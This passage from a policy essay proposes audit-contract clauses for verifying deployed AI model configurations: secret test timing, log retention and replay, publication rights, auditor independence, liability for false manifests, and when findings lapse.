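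The timing of tests matters as much as secrecy. Suppose Harbour's provider quietly ran a paid promotion in four weeks of the year. An auditor who tested in twelve randomly chosen weeks would have about a 66% chance of overlapping with at least one of them. If the provider knew the twelve weeks in advance, it could avoid them all.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's prompts without consent. That promise conflicts with secret testing, because the provider can't give special protection to requests it can't recognise. The contract should therefore provide two channels. Confidential questions, such as tests of biological knowledge, go through an announced endpoint where the provider keeps nothing. Ordinary questions go through ordinary accounts under standard customer terms, and the auditor never relies on the same questions again.

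### Logs and supervised replay

The retention clause must require records to be kept for longer than it takes people to notice a fault. Anthropic took 44 days to end its 2025 misrouting on every cloud platform. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, the records of the first two weeks would have been gone by then. A 90-day retention period would have covered the whole episode.

The provider could keep hashes and seeds for all requests but the full text of only a random sample, chosen after it has committed to the day's log. Keeping every conversation for 90 days would be intrusive and might break promises to customers. If Harbour answers a million requests a day, a sample of 0.1% contains 1,000 answers, and a fault that affected 0.8% of requests would appear in about eight of them. The provider would have to tell customers about the sample and let them exclude their conversations.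 The contract should require the provider to keep retired weights, prompts and software for as long as anyone may dispute an answer.

The contract should give the provider a deadline, such as five working days, to replay any answers the auditor picks by recomputing them on a supervised server.

The audit contract should also state what happens if the provider can't produce a log entry or refuses access. Financial auditors who are denied evidence can qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals. Under an adverse-inference clause, an answer that the provider can't replay counts as a failure, so the provider can't avoid a failure by deleting the record.

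### The right to publish

The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI show what evaluators have to negotiate. A contract should let the provider request redactions only for listed reasons, such as security weaknesses, personal data and trade secrets, and only within a fixed period, perhaps 15 working days, after which the auditor can publish. An arbitrator should settle disputes quickly, and the auditor should always be free to say that a redaction affects the conclusions.

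Audit contracts should exempt from redaction the manifests and dates that the audit covered, the tests that failed, and any access that the provider refused. An auditor can report that 980 of 1,000 sampled answers matched a manifest with a given hash without revealing any of the system prompt. This makes configuration audits easier to publish than most safety assessments, where the evidence may be secret.

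The auditor also needs to hear from staff. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions. The contract should let the auditor choose interviewees, speak to them in private and accept documents from them about the audited configuration. It should also bar the provider from punishing employees who cooperate.

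### Appointment and payment

An auditor who depends on the provider for future work has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and roughly $27 million for consulting to it, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors sell no consulting to the companies they audit and avoid relying on any one client for much of their income. In other professions, the usual warning level is 10–15% of a firm's fees coming from one client, but there are so few frontier AI companies that specialist auditors might struggle to stay below that level.

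METR refuses payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* discloses that companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes a finding can decline to invite it back.

A fixed term would protect the auditor better. A customers' association or standards body could appoint the auditor for three years, and the provider could end the appointment only for a serious breach that an arbitrator confirmed. Customers could fund the audits. If 200 business customers each paid $5,000 a year, they would raise $1 million, roughly the starting price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a single AAL-2 audit. The auditor would then answer to people who want to know about faults, although customers may also prefer a cheap audit to a thorough one.

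### Liability for false declarations

The contract should treat every signed manifest as a warranty, so that the provider is liable if it is untrue. Customers who rely on the manifest should be able to enforce the warranty themselves, because an auditor who discovers a secret brand bonus has usually not lost any money.

The payment has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a provider gains G from a false declaration and the auditor catches it with probability p, the fixed payment L deters the provider only if

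p × L > G

Suppose that sending customers to a smaller model saves a provider $2 million and the auditor has a 25% chance of finding out. The contract's penalty must exceed $8 million to remove the incentive. If signed responses raised the chance to 80%, a penalty of just over $2.5 million would be enough. Better evidence allows smaller penalties, which make a provider more likely to sign the contract.

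The contract should penalize mistakes less than lies, because a routing fault like Anthropic's can make a declaration false without anyone intending to deceive. It could reduce the payment the provider owes if the provider reports an error within 72 hours of discovering it, and remove any limit on damages if a manager knew that the manifest was false.

### When a finding lapses

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. With a manifest, the contract can link each finding to the manifest lines that support it.

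| Finding about Harbour | Changes that suspend it | Example of a change that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 98% of requests for help with forging prescriptions | Weights, chat template, system prompt, sampler, filters, serving code | New shop listings in the search index |
| Has no brand bonus in its score policy | Score policy, serving code | A stricter misuse filter |
| Sends 5% of traffic to another model | Routing list | A new spelling rule in the system prompt |

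A suspended finding may still be correct. The public register would show that the finding applied to the earlier manifest and that the auditor has not yet confirmed it for the new one. The auditor could rerun the refusal test automatically within a day and restore the finding if the result is within the agreed tolerance. Findings should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, because a search component that reads the open web can change what users see even when the manifest stays the same.

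### Developers' objections

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and wants it to be secure and fit for purpose. But Reuters reported that in negotiations two of its members, Anthropic and OpenAI, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. The same information can be both commercially valuable and relevant to a model's risks.

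For configuration audits, the auditor can answer most of this objection by checking hidden files against their hashes on the provider's premises and taking away only the result. Companies already let accountants and prospective buyers read secret documents under similar restrictions. Some exposure remains because an auditor who reads the score policy learns which brands have paid for promotion, and an auditor with rival clients might carry ideas between them. A provider could reasonably ask for separate teams for rival clients and a waiting period before an auditor's staff join a competitor.

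Security is a more serious concern, since every additional person with access to the weights is another target for thieves. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk is a strong argument against letting auditors remove weights or logs from the provider's premises, but a weaker one against a replay server that stays there and releases only scores. Checking a configuration also requires much less access than investigating a model's motives, for which METR wants training code and internal tools. In a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, protected chips kept each side's material hidden from the other during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in service.

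Developers could also object that audits would slow down urgent fixes. A requirement for prior approval would do so, but the clauses above only require the provider to log the change, which its deployment software can do in seconds, and the auditor examines it afterwards. Most of the work falls to the auditor, who may have to review several changes a week with a small staff. Automatic tests can handle routine edits, but someone still has to read the unusual ones, and the provider should not have to hold back an update during that review.
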